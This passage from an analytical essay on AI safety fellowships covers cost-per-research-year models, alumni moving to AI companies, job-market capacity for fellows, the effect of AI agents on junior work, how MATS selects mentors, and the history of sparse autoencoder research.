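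For each participant, the model multiplies these factors for every year of a 60-year period and adds up the results:

Research years = sum over all years of (time spent on research × type of job × ability × relevance × productivity × discount for delay × chance of still working in AI)

The estimated benefit is the difference between the relevant research years expected with the program and without it. In a simple example, a $200,000 program supports 10 students, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and then working for 58 years. With the program, they would work on a relevant topic, so each student adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 expected research years. Without it, they would work on something irrelevant, which counts as zero. The program therefore produces 11.6 expected research years, at a cost of about $17,000 each.

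The full model adds realistic values for ability, delay and the rest. The last column below divides each cost by the benefit.

| Program | Cost | Research years gained | Cost per research year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | $2,900 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | $7,000 |
| Summer course in machine-learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | $52,000 |
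| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | $209,000 |
| *For comparison:* paying a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | $6,000 |
| *For comparison:* paying a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | $29,000 |

One year of a scientist's work counts as 84 because the modelers assumed someone 10 times as able as average, working on a topic 10 times as relevant. Multiplying these gives 100, and small adjustments for delay and productivity reduce it to 84. A different view of which topics matter could change any row just as much. The modelers found that two plausible opinions about relevance could lead to results a thousand times apart.

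The model also treats research as 20% less valuable for each year it is delayed, partly because early work can shape a young field. Atlas does so badly partly because its high school students take years to become researchers, and partly because of its high cost per student. Someone who expects powerful AI within a few years would discount delayed research even more steeply and prefer programs for people who can start work immediately, as most MATS fellows can.

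An exchange under Arb's assessment converted the camp's result into the same unit. If a new researcher costs $30,000 and works for 10 years, each year costs $3,000, about the same as the undergraduate stipends. But after the 20% discount, the 10 years are worth about 4.5. If half of the new researchers become engineers, whose work the calculation ignored, the cost rises to about $13,000 per research year. A three-year delay before they start would roughly double that. The camp would then cost more per research year than the student group and less than the summer course.

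The ranking is a weak guide to which program to fund. CAIS doesn't necessarily endorse the numbers in full, and the modelers said most of their assumptions were brief guesses by practitioners, which the modelers then adjusted. They didn't discuss the Atlas values with its key organizers, who were too busy. The model at least didn't favor CAIS's own summer course. But the crucial input, what students would have done without the program, is an assumption here too, and Arb at least looked at what 101 people had done.

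### Do the programs supply AI companies with staff?

All these estimates assume that producing more researchers is good. Critics argue that some of these researchers will help AI companies build more powerful systems. Fellows learn to run experiments on language models, a skill companies need for both capabilities and safety research. Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*, listed this among the common criticisms of programs that expand the field and called the concerns real and important.

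Few alumni seem to work openly on AI capabilities. In the 2024 survey, one respondent in 72 (1.4%) reported doing so. MATS first published a figure of 7%, then corrected it because two of the five people counted were outside the survey's scope and two others had answered too late. Including the late answers would give 3 of 74 (4.1%). Two of those three worked on pretraining at Anthropic, one of them alongside alignment, and the third worked on safety-related start-ups. Clay's rough estimate for the nine fellowships was similar, with about 30 people (4.5%) at leading AI companies outside their safety teams.

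Kidd replied that most MATS fellows would have worked in AI or machine learning anyway, so the program doesn't add to the companies' supply of staff. Kidd also argued that MATS recruits mainly people who already care about safety, and that the good from one more safety researcher outweighs the harm from one more person working on capabilities.

The first two parts answer the objection fairly well, but they also weaken the case that MATS changes careers. If fellows were already committed to safety, many would have worked on it without MATS. The program does the most good when it persuades people heading for ordinary AI jobs to work on safety instead, but they may also be the most likely to go back to those jobs.

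The third part depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose a program adds 30 people to safety research and five to capabilities teams they would not otherwise have joined. It does more harm than good only if one extra capabilities researcher does more than six times as much harm as one extra safety researcher does good. Someone could believe that if they think safety research is close to useless or AI companies are moving dangerously fast. As a reader of Clay's post pointed out, employment figures can't show what people would have done without the programs, and the programs may be moving people in either direction.

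The alumni on companies' safety teams are harder to classify. MATS counts them as working on alignment, and Anthropic says the same of the fellows it hires. Defenders of these jobs argue that some safety research requires direct access to the strongest models, and that whoever builds very powerful AI ought to have a good safety team. But safety research can also make a product more useful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It made chatbots better behaved and much easier to sell. Kidd acknowledged in the exchange with Thomas-Walters that people in the field seriously disagree about whether the technique was good or bad for safety.

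Programs can also try to admit people who are less likely to switch. When planning its Autumn 2026 round, MATS considered selecting more strongly for commitment to safety, as an internal memo had urged. An earlier analysis scored applicants on their theory of change, meaning their explanation of how their work would reduce risks from AI. Mentors ranked 15.1% of the applicants who scored in the top fifth, compared with 3.8% of those who scored in the bottom fifth.

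That result shows that mentors tend to choose people who explain themselves well, but not that those people stay in safety. An applicant who has read a lot of LessWrong can write a convincing theory of change without believing it. MATS could check whether high scorers stay in safety by comparing past fellows' scores with their current employers, which it has been looking up since at least 2024.

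## Can the field employ the researchers it trains?

In April 2026, the organizations Kairos and Constellation estimated that about 20 research fellowships would produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year. By comparison, MATS took about four years to train its first 446. Most alumni of the older programs seem to have found work in AI safety, but the field has never had to employ new people at this rate.

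### Checking the yearly figure

Kairos runs SPAR and Constellation runs the Astra fellowship, so both know the programs well. But they gave the figure in a post announcing the Generator Residency, a three-month program for 15 to 30 people who want to run programs or organizations instead of doing research. A high count of research fellows supported their case for the residency. They did not publish a list of the programs or explain how they arrived at the figure.

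Known cohort sizes allow a rough check. MATS places about 120 fellows per cohort and now runs three cohorts a year. ERA hired 31 people in one older round.

| Program | Basis | Fellows a year |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR | Two rounds of 137 projects, assuming three people on each | 820 |
| MATS | Three cohorts of 120 | 360 |
| AI Safety Camp | One edition, as in 2024 | 130 |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Just over 200 people in about 20 months | 120 |
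| ERA | Two rounds of 31 | 62 |
| GovAI | The 2026 winter (UK) and summer (Washington) groups | 52 |

These six programs account for about 1,540 people. The other 14 or so would each need to train between 33 and 69 people to reach the estimate, which is plausible for programs the size of ERA or GovAI.

The estimate is plausible only if it includes part-time programs, though. Without SPAR and AI Safety Camp, the other four programs total under 600 fellows, and each of the remaining 16 would need about 90 to 120 a year to reach the estimate, roughly as many as an entire MATS cohort. A large share of the 2,000 to 2,500 therefore probably spent 5 to 20 hours a week on a project while working or studying. Many of them may not have wanted a new job when it ended. The figure also seems to count places, so someone who did SPAR in spring and MATS in autumn would be counted twice.

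The number of jobs is even less certain. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed everything she could find about hiring in the field. The latest headcount she considered high-quality was from 2023. Kairos and Constellation put the current workforce at a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles, but didn't explain how they got those numbers.

Even a good headcount would not show how many people the field can hire. That depends on how fast it grows and how many people leave:

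Openings per year = number of researchers × (growth rate + share who leave)

If the field has 3,000 researchers, grows by 25% a year and loses 10% of its researchers a year, it would have 1,050 openings a year. With 10% growth, it would have 600. About 1,300 fellows finish programs other than SPAR and AI Safety Camp, based on the midpoint of the Kairos and Constellation estimate minus the 950 people in those two programs. These fellows would compete for the openings with experienced people from outside the field. Most of the fellows could find a research job at 25% growth, but most could not at 10%.

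### Competition for places

Getting into a fellowship is already hard. Zurek found acceptance rates below 3% at many programs, in research she had not yet published. Larkin cites a May 2026 guide that gives rates of 3–10% at the selective full-time programs, about 20% at part-time remote ones, and 1.6% at the Anthropic Fellows Program. ERA received 631 applications for 31 places, a rate of 4.9%.

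These rates depend on whom a program counts as an applicant. In Summer 2026, MATS made offers to 5.7% of everyone who applied but to 16% of those who reached its last stage. The rates also understate the chance of getting into at least one program, because people apply to several. Someone with an independent 4% chance at each of five programs would have an 18% chance of at least one offer. In practice the chances aren't independent, since the same strong applicants tend to get several offers.

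An applicant who wrote *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) is an example. The applicant spent about 60 hours on seven applications:

| Program | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 22 | Rejected after a work test |
| Astra | 17.5 | Accepted |
| SPAR | 9 | Accepted, after a mistaken rejection |
| LASR Labs | 4 | Declined the final interview |
| MARS (a part-time program) | 4 | Rejected in the second round |
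| ERA | 3.5 | Accepted |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI internship | 3 | No decision yet |

The post also suggests that some programs struggle with the number of applications. SPAR rejected the applicant from every project, although two mentors wanted to work with them, and reversed the decision after the mentors got in touch. MARS sent a rejection email that revealed the names of everyone else it had rejected in that round. The Center for Human-Compatible AI accidentally invited all its applicants to the second stage, sent rejections an hour later, and sent them again the following week.

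Other people have had less success. Christopher Clay, who also traced fellowship alumni on LinkedIn, had completed a selective fellowship for pre-university students and expected to reach the next stage fairly easily. He applied to other fellowships for six months without success. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026) describes several months of mostly unsuccessful applications in AI safety, after some success with research assistant jobs elsewhere. A commenter on Zurek's review wrote that most of the fellowships and jobs are in the United States and Europe, and that the few open to people elsewhere are for technical specialists.

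If the 2,077 unsuccessful applicants to MATS for Summer 2026 each spent only two hours applying, they spent more than 4,000 hours in total, or about two years of full-time work.

Zurek reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, despite the competition. She suggests that governance programs may have trouble finding applicants who meet their basic requirements. Programs may also fail to recognize qualified applicants, since reviewers with thousands of applications can spend little time on each, and even the best selection methods predict performance only moderately well. Or a program may have a desk and a stipend available but no mentor who wants another fellow. ERA, however, hired more people than it had planned in its older round because the applications were so good.

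Programs could waste less of this effort by sharing application materials and results. Astra already accepts the references and coding score that an applicant submitted to MATS. Zurek proposes that programs tell applicants when they met the standard but were rejected for lack of space, and that other programs let those applicants skip the first round. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) collects rejection letters and offers templates that point people toward other opportunities. These changes would help good applicants find existing places, but they wouldn't create jobs.

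### Why employers want people who can work alone

In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about whom they needed. They described a bottleneck that works like this:

1. Few researchers are experienced enough to supervise others, and each can take on only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls.
2. An organization with money to spend therefore still can't hire many juniors.
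3. It looks for people who need little supervision, which usually means experienced researchers who can set their own direction.
4. It can't afford a mistake, so it relies on the strongest evidence available. That is usually having worked with the person, or a recommendation from a colleague whose standards it knows. Both count for more than credentials, interviews or even publications.

A simple model shows how tight this constraint can be:

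Juniors hired per year = supervisors × juniors per supervisor ÷ years until a junior can work alone

If 300 people in the field can supervise two juniors each, and a junior needs two years of supervision, employers can take on 300 juniors a year. Hiring 1,000 a year would require 1,000 supervisors. But if a third of those 300 juniors later become supervisors themselves, each year's intake eventually adds 100. The shortage could shrink quickly once those people are ready, but only if employers are willing to train them first.

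Fellowships and jobs both take up senior researchers' time. MATS has about 100 mentors for the 120 fellows in a cohort, and many mentors give a fellow only an hour or two a week for ten weeks. The field may therefore have enough senior researchers to supervise thousands of people on short projects, but not enough to supervise most of them in jobs afterward.

A fellowship can still help a fellow get past the fourth step, because a mentor who has watched them work can recommend them with some authority. *Surprising lessons from my research scientist job search* (Yong, 2026) describes a case where the system worked well. In autumn 2025, Yong, a PhD student at Brown University, applied for jobs in both AI safety and multilingual language models. The offers were mostly for multilingual work and post-training (the later stages of training a model), because few of Yong's papers were about safety.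 Yong turned them down, joined Astra, restarted the search in mid-May 2026 and had attractive offers within about a month. But Yong had already spent years doing research, so an employer could expect to supervise Yong much less than a recent graduate.

People without a fellowship have to get this evidence another way. Madeleine L's *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)* (2026) summarizes the advice she collected, mainly at a conference in Oxford, as "Do things. Ideally with other people." Working with others gives a beginner faster feedback and gives someone a reason to vouch for them.

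The employers in Teichman's interviews disagreed about how fellowships could help them more. Some found three months too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. Several wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of qualities such as speed, independence and judgment, because professors tend to call all their students brilliant. Rating each quality separately might add little information, since MATS mentors who rate a fellow highly on one quality mostly rate them highly on the others.

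Besides supervision, hiring depends on approval for extra positions, which some large organizations couldn't get even though they had the capacity to take on more people. The leading AI companies also have jobs applying safety research to their products, but they usually fill them with engineers who already know the company's systems. Those jobs require years of experience with large codebases, which a fellowship doesn't provide.

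Teichman presented the findings as impressions from interviews, not a quantitative study, and spoke to fewer people about governance than about technical work. MATS also benefits from the conclusion that employers need fellowships to identify good people. Zurek reaches similar conclusions about senior researchers, but her review draws heavily on MATS's publications, so it is only partly independent support. She also cites similar findings from BlueDot, another training organization.

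### Too many researchers and too few managers?

In August 2025, Clay argued that the field was training the wrong mix of people. Clay knew of more than 20 full-time fellowships, but only three were for people who didn't want to do research. None of those three accepted more than 2% of applicants. Yet 25 leaders in effective altruism said in a survey that they most wanted to recruit for leadership, policy expertise and skill in dealing with the media.

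Clay described three effects of this imbalance. Programs reject people who are good but not exceptional at research, even if they would be outstanding at advocacy or government work. Newcomers conclude that research is the only way in. Employers favor former research fellows even for management jobs, because a research fellowship looks like proof of commitment to the field. Clay suspected that employers filling a senior management job would consider a researcher who had been through MATS more committed than an experienced manager from a technology company.

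Someone who had done a lot of hiring replied that they would choose the MATS researcher too, but for another reason. They could teach a researcher to manage people adequately, but couldn't teach a manager enough about the technical work to set priorities well. They had also hired several people who looked less committed than either of Clay's applicants. But they agreed that a reviewer who recognizes MATS on a résumé knows what success there means, and might overlook an equally good person with an unfamiliar background. Clay said the reply had changed their mind.

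A former civil servant agreed that technical people can learn to lead more easily than leaders can learn mathematics. The former civil servant had once taught a technical course to non-technical staff at an effective altruism organization, and every participant dropped out. Another commenter suggested that so few organizations train beginners in operations because mistakes there can damage the whole organization, while a weak research project mostly wastes a mentor's time.

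These replies support hiring researchers to lead research teams. They are less relevant to finance, event management or public communication, where technical knowledge matters less. Zurek says organizations can usually fill jobs such as finance and law with outside specialists, while jobs such as running a training program require knowledge of the field. For senior operations jobs, employers often have to choose between committed people with little experience and experienced people with little connection to AI safety.

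Kairos and Constellation later counted about seven fellowships for non-researchers, with around 300 fellows in 2026. They said that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract zero to five, even when hundreds apply. They based this on their own experience and conversations with about 30 senior people. Their definition of "qualified" included strong commitment to the mission and good knowledge of AI safety, so some of the shortage comes from what employers ask for.

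The ratio of research fellows to other fellows is, by itself, weak evidence of a shortage of non-researchers. Kairos and Constellation's estimates imply seven or eight research fellows for every non-research fellow, but the field has a few thousand researchers and a few hundred other staff, a ratio of about ten to one. On those numbers, programs already train non-researchers in at least the proportion that the field employs them. The difficulty of filling vacancies is better evidence of a shortage, and suggests that organizations want a different mix of staff from the one they have or that existing programs teach the wrong skills.

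### What automation does to beginners' work

AI may remove some of the jobs that fellows now train for. Teichman's interviewees mostly wanted what MATS calls "iterators", people who can quickly run experiments on an established research agenda. But they expected to need fewer junior staff to carry out technical work within two to five years. Most of the technical organizations expected "connectors", who create new research directions, to become more valuable within two years.

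They also found that AI tools helped senior engineers much more than junior ones. Experienced engineers noticed when AI-written code was poorly designed and told the AI how to improve it. Beginners often accepted the code as it was, and somebody later had to rewrite it.

AI agents have improved a lot since those interviews. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents, without help, completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Much of a beginner's work consists of tasks that take a few hours, such as rerunning an experiment with a different setting.

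How much time this saves depends on how quickly someone can check the results. Suppose a researcher has ten tasks that take three hours each, gives them all to an agent first, and redoes the ones that fail. The table shows the total time, assuming failed attempts are useless.

| | March (23% success) | October (46% success) |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 30 hours | 30 hours |
| Agent, half an hour to check each result | 28 hours | 21 hours |
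| Agent, an hour to check each result | 33 hours | 26 hours |

In March, a slow checker would have done better without the agent. By October, slow and fast checkers would both save time, but the fast checker would save more than twice as much. The calculation also assumes that the researcher catches every failure, which is harder for a beginner.

Anthropic gives a similar reason for its Residency, the program for established professors, founders and senior engineers. It believes that as models improve, the ability to frame an agenda and judge what is worth doing is increasingly what matters most in AI research. Senior people in other quantitative fields often have that ability already, so the Residency doesn't require a background in machine learning and includes time for self-study. The company notes that many of its senior researchers started out in fields such as physics and neuroscience.

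The format doesn't entirely match the reasoning, because Anthropic recruits residents for their ability to choose problems but has them work on problems its own researchers have outlined. Residents also need mentors, so at first they take up more of senior researchers' time. If they stay in the field, they could become the supervisors it lacks much sooner than recent graduates could. Anthropic still takes beginners through its fellowship, which it says showed how quickly new researchers can contribute.

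Relying on experienced people from other fields would leave the longer-term problem of how beginners develop research judgment. Teichman's interviewees considered this perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. Researchers usually develop it by running many experiments and seeing which ones were worth running. If agents run the experiments and employers hire only people who already have good judgment, beginners will have fewer chances to acquire it.

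### The case for juniors with AI assistants

Cheap AI labor could also make juniors more useful. A beginner with a good question once needed a team, or months of programming, to answer it. Now agents can write the code and run the experiments, so one person can try several questions in the same time and learn sooner which were worth asking. Teichman, replying to a comment on the interview findings, passed on a suggestion that new research agendas combined with automation could speed up AI safety work. That would help juniors with original ideas more than those whose main skill is carrying out other people's.

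AI could also ease the shortage of supervisors. Suppose a senior researcher has eight hours a week for supervision and each junior needs four. If an AI system can answer half the juniors' questions, for example by finding bugs or explaining an unfamiliar method, the researcher can supervise four juniors instead of two. In the earlier model, that would double the number of juniors the field could hire. The saving would be smaller if supervisors spend most of their time deciding what to do next, which employers still expect people to do.

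Neither prediction has much of a track record. When a reader asked how well MATS's 2024 report on hiring needs had held up, Teichman said nobody had formally checked, but that the report's broad categories still seemed sound.

For now, AI labor costs too much for a junior researcher outside a large company to use it as freely as people inside one. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $48,000 over 20 working days. An Autumn 2026 MATS fellow had a compute budget of $8,000 a month, a sixth of that amount, and may also have needed that budget to train or run the models they studied.

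## Who decides what these researchers work on?

A program mostly determines what its fellows will work on when it chooses its mentors, before anyone applies. At SPAR, applicants choose from projects that mentors have already described. At MATS, they apply to a mentor's stream and settle on the project later. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, an applicant's account, notes this difference. GovAI leaves more to the fellow. Its *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) describes each fellow doing a governance project "of their choice" with a supervisor's guidance.

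In a company's own program, the company's priorities come first, and Anthropic fellows choose among projects that fit them.

Volunteers and independent researchers don't have a mentor to satisfy, but they still need resources. An EleutherAI member can start work on almost anything, and needs other people's agreement only when a project requires more computing power than they have. An independent researcher writes their own proposal but has to convince a fund manager. Habryka backed Alex Turner's proposal despite doubts about its subject, but another manager might not have.

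### How MATS chooses its mentors

The most detailed public account of such a choice is *MATS mentor selection*, which covers the winter 2024–25 program. For that program, 87 researchers applied to be mentors and together asked for 223 fellows, but MATS expected to take 80. For the following summer's program, 115 people applied to be mentors.

MATS listed about 100 possible advisers, invited about 30 of them and ended up with the 12 who were available. They worked at safety nonprofits, on AI companies' safety teams, at policy think tanks and at grantmakers. Most rated only applicants whose research they knew something about. For each one, an adviser could give:

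- a rating from 1 to 10
- the minimum and the ideal number of fellows
- how confident they were in the rating
- any conflict of interest

At least three advisers rated every applicant except one, who had applied late. The median applicant had four ratings.

MATS then averaged the scores, adjusting for confidence and conflicts of interest. As a rule of thumb, it accepted everyone with a 7 or higher and some people between 5 and 7 who would make the research more varied. It chose these cut-offs partly because they would fill about 80 places.

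MATS used the advisers' ratings and recommendations to decide how many fellows each mentor got. For returning mentors, it also considered feedback from research managers and past fellows. Some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS had offered, so it gave the spare places to other mentors and to people on its waiting list. It also admitted one latecomer because they were very prominent in the field. The cohort ended up with 77 fellows.

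Averaging favors researchers whom nobody strongly objects to. Under the rule of thumb, three ratings of 7 would get someone in. Someone rated 10, 6 and 4 would average 6.7 and depend on MATS's discretion, even though one adviser gave the highest possible rating. On Lightcone Commons, by contrast, one enthusiastic evaluator with enough money to assign can get a project funded.

MATS knew its advisers might be biased, and it used the places for people rated between 5 and 7 partly to correct for this. It also gave special attention to specialists' ratings in neglected areas, but some areas had few specialists. Six of the 12 advisers worked on interpretability and six on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), while only one worked on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason and act. Because each applicant received at least three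 ratings, someone in agent foundations had to impress at least two advisers from other fields.

The table shows how each type of research fared. "Agency" includes agent foundations and research on cooperation between AI systems. The acceptance rates and the last column are calculated from MATS's counts.

| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
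| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 2.1 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 1.3 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 1.7 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 2.6 |

Interpretability researchers had the lowest acceptance rate, but those who got in received the most fellows each. Governance mentors received half as many.

MATS at first kept its advisers' names secret because it thought they would be more honest if they didn't fear a backlash. It compared the process to anonymous peer review. One reader objected that knowing how many advisers came from each field did almost nothing to help outsiders judge whether to trust them, and that anonymous review is a recent practice in science without a great record. MATS later named 10 of the 12 advisers, along with five more who joined for Summer 2025.

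The names were more informative than the totals. They included Neel Nanda, who had mentored MATS fellows the previous winter, and Ethan Perez of Anthropic. MATS ignored any ratings that advisers gave themselves, but that can't correct for experts' tendency to think well of people who share their approach.

### Did MATS move away from interpretability?

In winter 2023–24, 52% of MATS fellows' final presentations involved interpretability. Rocket and colleagues announced afterward that MATS would reduce interpretability's dominance and support governance mentors, because they were concerned about the program's effect on the whole field. MATS had about 60 fellows, and the group estimated that there were about 500 technical safety researchers, so a lopsided choice of mentors could unintentionally steer AI safety research.

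MATS reduced the share of its fellows working on interpretability, as it had said it would. The share was 44% that winter, according to a comment by Nanda, and 23% a year later. MATS describes the change as deliberate. If it had accepted interpretability applicants at the same rate as mentor applicants overall, it would have had about 11 interpretability mentors instead of seven.

Governance grew more slowly. A commenter who worked in AI policy argued that MATS couldn't treat its fellows' interests as a given, because it had chosen both the fellows and their mentors. The commenter pointed to ERA, where two-thirds of fellows were going to work on governance or technical governance. MATS replied that it had trouble finding mentors. Of the seven governance researchers it had approached for summer 2023, only one was interested. It thought other governance fellowships were already using most of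 the available people, and that some researchers might not want to be associated with MATS's intellectual community.

This explanation was less convincing by winter 2024–25, when 15 governance and strategy researchers applied to be mentors and MATS accepted six. Some of the other nine may have had poor ratings, but MATS was no longer short of applicants.

The program now covers many more subjects. It added tracks for biosecurity and for founding new organizations in autumn 2026. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* names 62 different streams for Winter 2027, some of them in more than one track:

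| Track | Streams | Also in the empirical track |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 37 | – |
| Policy and governance | 12 | 0 |
| Biosecurity | 9 | 7 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 7 | 0 |
| Founding and field-building | 7 | 1 |
| Theory | 6 | 4 |
| Systems security | 4 | 1 |

Sixty percent of the streams involve experiments on AI models, and all but two of the theory streams are also in the empirical track. The share of fellows doing each kind of work may differ, because a stream can take one fellow or many.

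### What mentors offer in other programs

In December 2026, Garg tried to survey the whole field by collecting the projects and mentor streams that MATS, SPAR, Pivotal (a nine-week fellowship in London) and AI Safety Camp had listed publicly, and labeling each with its research themes. Garg treats every project as a senior researcher's bet on what will matter, so the combined list shows where those bets are concentrated. The first theme Garg names in the results is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal parts.

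The table groups the labels on SPAR's 137 projects for spring 2026. SPAR labels its own projects, and a project can have several. How large a theme looks depends a lot on these labels.

| Theme | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Governance or policy (eight labels) | 39 | 28% |
| Alignment | 32 | 23% |
| Evaluations (two labels) | 30 | 22% |
| Interpretability (two labels) | 25 | 18% |
| AI security | 19 | 14% |
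| AI strategy | 17 | 12% |
| Biosecurity | 13 | 9% |

Mechanistic interpretability alone accounts for 19 projects, or 14%. The other six interpretability projects have the label "developmental interpretability", which SPAR uses loosely. It gave that label to a project on making a model's calculations exactly reproducible, but it used only "alignment" for a project that rewards one model for provoking unusual internal activity in another. Labeling the projects more strictly or loosely could therefore change interpretability's share by several percentage points.

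Interpretability doesn't dominate SPAR on any of these counts. But a list of projects shows what mentors offered, not what participants worked on, because some projects attract a large team and others may attract nobody.

### Who started the work on sparse autoencoders?

Companies influence what outside researchers study, but the influence can also go the other way. Several leading companies invested heavily in sparse autoencoders soon after a group of outsiders published promising results with them.

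The outsiders' paper was *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (September 2023), by Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Logan Riggs, Robert Huben and Lee Sharkey. Three of them listed EleutherAI as an affiliation, and Cunningham also listed MATS. Both EleutherAI and Apollo Research could reasonably claim credit for the paper.

The researchers wanted to solve a basic problem in interpretability. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so knowing that it is active doesn't reveal much. One explanation, called superposition, is that the model has to keep track of more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as an overlapping pattern across many neurons.

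A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to separate these patterns. It takes the model's activations *h*, turns them into a longer list of numbers *f* called features, and then tries to reconstruct the original activations from the features:

f = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Df

Here W, b and D are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

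Loss = (squared difference between h and ĥ) + α × (sum of the features)

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction, and the second discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once. Suppose it can reconstruct some activations with an error of 1.0 using one feature of strength 3, or with an error of 0.8 using ten features whose strengths add up to 9. If α is 0.1, the losses are 1.3 and 1.7, so training favors the single feature despite its larger error. Researchers hope each feature will then correspond to one thing a person can recognize.

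Cunningham and colleagues tried this on small models from EleutherAI's Pythia series. To check whether the features made sense, they had a language model describe each one from examples and tested how well the description predicted where the feature would be active. The features scored better than individual neurons and patterns from older statistical methods.

Less than three weeks later, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which applied much the same method to a one-layer model and studied the resulting features in more depth. Neither group could have copied the other's project in that time, but both built on earlier public work. Anthropic had described the problem of superposition in 2022 and suggested looking for a larger set of features as one solution. That December, Sharkey and two colleagues at Leahy and Black's company, Conjecture, published early results with sparse autoencoders.

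The outsiders therefore published slightly earlier, but the two groups were working in parallel on a problem that a leading company had helped define. Anthropic would almost certainly have continued its work without the outsiders' paper.

The companies' investment grew quickly. In May 2024, Anthropic used the method to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and Cunningham was by then a co-author. OpenAI followed in June with a study of GPT-4 whose first author was Leo Gao, a co-founder of EleutherAI. That summer, Google DeepMind released hundreds of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. The outsiders may have influenced the companies more by going to work for them than by publishing the paper.

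In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and the team gave the autoencoders lower priority. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Nanda and six others, described a broader change in the team's work, from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe.

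A change of mind like this can quickly affect what newcomers work on. Nanda mentored ten of the 63 MATS fellows in winter 2023–24, setting the direction for their work. Nanda and Josh Engels, another of the eight, both have streams in the Winter 2027 program.

Other outsiders have continued to work on sparse autoencoders anyway. SPAR's spring 2026 list includes a project on a new type for reasoning models and another that combines the method with formal verification. These projects may be keeping a useful idea alive after a large company lost interest, or they may show that newcomers are slow to learn about negative results. The continued work will have been justified if the method proves useful for something the DeepMind team didn't test.

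### Do short projects favor quick experiments?

Some people in AI safety think the field rewards quick results too much. Someone who runs a safety program commented on Transformer, a publication about AI, that the community puts too much emphasis on fast progress within existing lines of research and spends too little time checking its assumptions.

One theoretical program's experience supports part of this criticism. The Dovetail fellowship, whose participants read and discussed mathematical work together, had produced no papers when an organizer wrote *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*. The organizer said they had no results yet, and thought that comparable projects at other programs mostly led to papers when they centered on an experiment. An experiment usually produces some result within weeks, even if it is disappointing, while someone trying to prove a theorem may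 have nothing to show after three months. Donors who compare programs by their papers will therefore tend to favor experiments.

*Why I funded PIBBSS*, written by someone at MATS, makes a similar point about MATS itself. It argues that "connectors", the people who create new research directions, would ideally have 12 to 24 months to develop, and that MATS was far from ideal for them because it was short and chose fellows to fit established mentors. MATS's extension is longer now, which solves part of the problem, but fellows still have only ten weeks to earn a place in it.

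PIBBSS was meant to fill this gap by bringing in researchers from fields such as biology and the social sciences, but its work still moved closer to the mainstream. In its review of the 2024 fellowship, PIBBSS reported more work on present-day machine learning than the year before, and its main results included advances in mechanistic interpretability. The organizers saw this as a success, and it may have been, since people from other fields can contribute to mainstream work too. But it suggests that even a program with an unusual purpose can move toward the most popular subjects.

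The pressure toward quick work varies between MATS tracks. For its biosecurity track, MATS wants technical work that could realistically change outcomes within 6 to 12 months, and expects a paper, prototype or other concrete product by the end of the program. It says AI is advancing dangerous biological capabilities faster than existing defenses can handle. For its theory track, MATS wants lasting conceptual progress instead of experimental results on today's models. It is betting that better experiments alone won't settle some of the hardest questions about alignment.

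Both approaches make sense, but there are far fewer places for the second. The range of subjects has become much broader since winter 2023–24, but methods have probably changed less because most projects still have to produce something within a few months.

### Shared mentors and a few donors

An applicant who dislikes the subjects at one program may find many of the same subjects at the next. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* includes mentors from Redwood Research and SecureBio, which also provide MATS streams. Lewis Hammond, who works on cooperation between AI systems, has mentored at Pivotal and advised MATS on which mentors to accept.

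Former fellows also carry research topics from one program to another. At least 16 of SPAR's 137 projects in spring 2026 had a mentor who listed MATS or the Anthropic Fellows Program as an affiliation. This is a good way to train mentors, and someone who has just finished a fellowship may explain the basics better than a senior researcher. But a newcomer at SPAR may then work on a variation of what a MATS mentor found interesting a year earlier.

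Donors can influence what fellows work on without naming a topic. According to Rocket and colleagues, the number of fellows MATS can support depends on its funding, which is partly determined by how enthusiastic funders are about that round's mentors. If MATS expects funders to like one kind of research, it can afford more fellows by choosing mentors who do it. MATS also considers whether an agenda could lead to a new way of thinking about the problem, and whether the mentor could easily find junior researchers without its help.

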